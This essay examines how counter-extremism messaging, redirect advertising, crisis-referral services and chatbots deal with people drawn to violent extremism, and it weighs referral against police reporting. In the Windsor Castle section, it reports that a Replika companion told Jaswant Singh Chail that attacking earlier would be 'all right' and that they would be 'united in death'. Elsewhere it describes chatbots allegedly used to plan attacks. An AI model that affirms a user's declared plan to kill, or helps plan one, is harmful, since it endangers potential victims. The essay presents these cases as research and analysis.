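Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, tested anti-ISIS messages on 886 American Muslims. Participants read a paragraph about the cruelty of ISIS, its leaders' lust for power or a Quranic verse against killing, attributed to the American government, an imam or a defector. A control group read about political systems. Overall, the messages slightly reduced support for ISIS. But support rose among people with a high "need for closure" (a preference for firm answers over ambiguity), whom the researchers considered at greater risk of radicalisation. The researchers concluded that policy makers should avoid counter-narratives.

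That advice goes further than the evidence. The researchers measured need for closure with only two statements, one about enjoying an orderly life and one about disliking unpredictability. Many people who would never consider joining ISIS could agree with both. Average support for ISIS was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is surprisingly high for statements such as "I like what the Islamic State (i.e., ISIS) is doing" and suggests that some participants answered carelessly. The score also combined approval of ISIS with willingness to join it, so readers can't tell from the published averages which changed.

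The messages were also short and the same for everyone. Each ended by calling ISIS's violence unacceptable, much like the reply OpenAI recommends to a user who is thinking of joining. The experiment is a reason to test such replies on people drawn to a movement, but it didn't test a conversation that responds to a person's own reasons.

#### Campaigns outside the laboratory

*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) covers 30 reports on 25 real campaigns, most of them against Islamist extremism. Only three reports measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two found no significant difference, and the third found that some attitudes improved while others got worse. The reviewers rated 21 of the 30 reports as low quality.

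Many campaigns seem to have reached people who already opposed extremist violence. Viewers often responded well when former extremists and their families told their own stories, though some thought the former extremists were weak or insincere. Hidden sponsorship caused more trouble. *Say No to Terror*, a campaign in the Middle East, did not reveal who was behind it and attracted suspicion and many parody videos.

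Researchers have also published plans for two more reviews, *Government‐Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism* and *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*. The second will cover effects on attitudes and behaviour.

### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method tries to reach people while they are looking for extremist material. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, proposed it, and the British firm Moonshot put it into practice. According to *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2019), Moonshot bought advertisements in 2015 and 2016 that appeared when people searched for violent extremist content. Anyone who clicked saw videos with more moderate views. Despite the method's name, these videos stay on the subject, unlike the question about music in the Alexa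 trial.

A limited evaluation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggested that the advertisements got people who were searching for violent material to see videos against it. That is an achievement, since most campaigns struggle to find the right audience. But clicks and viewing times don't show whether anyone changed their mind, because a committed extremist could watch a whole video to mock it. A description of the method from the EU's Radicalisation Awareness Network (2023) lists measures such as how far people engaged with the content, which content they engaged with most, and their age, sex and location.

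Choosing where to redirect people is also risky. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021) describes one case that went wrong. It calls the original idea a bait-and-switch, in which someone searching for "join Oath Keepers", an American militia, gets content that seems to fit the search but offers an alternative. A chatbot that promised arguments for the running example and then delivered a rebuttal would be using the same trick, and users who noticed would have good reason to distrust the rebuttal.

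A later version sends people to human helpers. Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme* evaluates a 2019 pilot in which Facebook offered people searching for white supremacist groups a link to Life After Hate or Exit Australia, organisations that help people leave such groups. Unlike a video, these organisations can give those who accept the offer practical help and personal contact.

### The Windsor Castle case

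On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail told him, "I am here to kill the Queen." In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika, as Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) reported for the BBC.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the sequence of events. Chail wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of unarmed Indians. He made the plan early in 2021, applied for military and police jobs to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December and told Sarai three days later that he was an assassin. The table shows some of what followed.

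| December 2021 | What Chail wrote | How the companion replied |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | He would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| 13th | Did it think he was mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so |
| 22nd | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right |
| 24th | He would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

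Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought the companion might have encouraged him, although it did not give him the idea, the motive or the weapon. The psychiatrist treating him said that Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions.

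Chail also gave the companion some credit for stopping him. He told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered its words that his purpose was to live, and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted this account. He found that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas, but had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Chail received a nine-year sentence, to begin in a secure hospital.

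The case shows that a companion bot can go along with a declared plan to kill, but not whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the bot. If Replika had refused to talk after he first mentioned being an assassin, he would have received neither the reassurance about his plan nor the remark he later remembered. He might have abandoned the plan sooner or carried it further.

Counting more cases wouldn't by itself solve this problem. More than a billion people use AI, so some violent people will have used a chatbot even if it had no influence on them. When someone describes a violent fantasy to a chatbot and then drops it, the case rarely reaches a court or a newspaper. To estimate the effect of a type of reply, researchers would need to compare similar users who received different replies, including all those who never became violent.

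### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

The later cases raise the different question of what a company should do with what it knows about a user. In February 2026, someone carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, write that the attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and that OpenAI did not contact the local police despite its safety team's recommendations. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), OpenAI had banned the attacker without telling the authorities, and the Canadian government threatened to intervene when this came out.

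Windeler and Rice also mention attacks in Pirkkala, Finland, and in Florida that the perpetrators may have used AI to plan. These reports concern help with planning and missed warnings. They don't establish that a chatbot made anyone more hateful, or that arguing with the attackers would have stopped them.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows the limits of a ban. Closing an account can stop someone from getting more help from that chatbot, but it doesn't alert anyone who could intervene, and the company can no longer see what the person is planning.

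### Chatbots that pass people to human helpers

ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, connects users of ChatGPT and other chatbots with crisis services. When a chatbot detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine finds a suitable service in a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. In April 2026, Reuters reported that the company was discussing a similar service for violent extremism with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism set up after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch.

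ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, expected the service to combine a specialised chatbot with referrals to human help. The technology was being tested but had no release date. An adviser to the Christchurch Call hoped to offer it to parents and to moderators of gaming forums. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher, told Reuters that its success might depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services it refers people to. Helpline volunteers trained in suicide prevention, for example, may not know how to respond to a neo-Nazi.

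The Christchurch Call Foundation is also helping to build a test of how ordinary chatbots handle these conversations. Windeler and Rice describe the test, in which a simulated user who is vulnerable to radicalisation talks to a chatbot over many turns. Experts who have worked with people leaving extremism help check that the scenarios are realistic and the scoring is sound. The test could show which chatbots begin to agree with the user after a long conversation, but not whether a good reply helps a real person. No published trial seems to have measured how chatbot conversations affect committed extremists.

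### When a belief becomes a danger

Most people with extreme beliefs never attack anyone. Carthy and colleagues stress that the feelings that can draw people towards extremism do not indicate or predict violent intentions. A chatbot that treated every hateful remark as a threat would be wrong almost every time and lose the chance to discuss the remark.

The danger is greater when a user moves from stating beliefs to calling for action, and greater still when the plan becomes specific. A user who says "They control the banks" is stating a belief, and one who adds "Somebody has to make them pay" is calling for action but hasn't named a person, place or time. If the user then asks when a particular synagogue is busiest and mentions having bought a knife, they have revealed a target and a weapon. At that point, the safety of the people in the synagogue matters much more than whether the theory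 about banks is accurate.

Such signs built up in Chail's messages. He called himself an assassin, tried out a product that hides human scent, said he would probably die, named his target and asked about timing. Most of these have innocent explanations on their own. Hunters use such products, and people on Replika often play roles. A system that judged each message separately could miss a pattern that was much clearer over two weeks. Remembering earlier messages would help, but it would also mean keeping a record of what users say about their politics and mental health.

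Asking a question can resolve some of the doubt about what a user means. If a user writes that "somebody has to make them pay", the chatbot can ask what they mean and whether they are thinking of hurting anyone. The answer may show that the user meant a boycott, or that they need urgent help, which a refusal to discuss the subject would not have revealed.

### Referring and reporting

A chatbot can refer users to a helpline or an exit programme and leave the choice to them, but a company that reports them to the police takes that choice away. The case for reporting is simple when someone has a target, a weapon and a date, because calling the police may save lives. Privacy is a weak objection when the alternative may be a massacre, and Howard's duty to rescue others when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable plainly applies.

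The strongest practical objection is false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be dangerous. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms without missing any real attackers, the police would still investigate about 1,000 innocent people along with the 90 attackers, or about 11 innocent people for each attacker.

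Some of the people reported would be novelists, or teenagers showing off. Others might be mentally ill, and armed police at the door could frighten them into the violence that the report was meant to prevent. Taylor told Reuters that ThroughLine had not decided whether its service would alert the authorities, and that it would consider the risk of escalation. Reporting may also discourage people from saying anything. Taylor said that people in distress tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell a person, and Chail wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai.

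Cutting people off also has drawbacks. Reuters cites a 2025 New York University study that found heavier moderation had led sympathisers of militant groups to move to less regulated services such as Telegram. Taylor said that if a chatbot shuts down the conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened".

A mistaken referral does much less harm than a mistaken report, so a chatbot can suggest help on weaker evidence than it would need to report someone. When Chail asked whether he was mad, the companion could have taken the question seriously and suggested that he talk to a doctor or a helpline. He might have ignored the suggestion, and he would still have had the crossbow. Once he had named the Queen as his target and was asking about timing, waiting for him to seek help would have been hard to defend.

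Exit programmes face the same tension between trust and public safety. In *Achieving Security and Disengagement through Cooperation* (2025), Mücke, von Reischach and West argue that prosecution and surveillance alone cannot produce lasting disengagement in Germany. But in eight of the studies they reviewed, Lewis and colleagues found warnings that counter-terrorism laws could undermine rehabilitation. Clients who expect a counsellor to tell the police everything have good reason to say very little.

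AI companies could reduce this problem by explaining in advance what they report, such as a credible plan to attack a particular person or place, and that they do not report hateful opinions. Some people planning attacks would then know what to hide. But a user who is only beginning to talk about a movement could discuss it, or ask for help in leaving, without having to guess whether the company will report the next message to the police.
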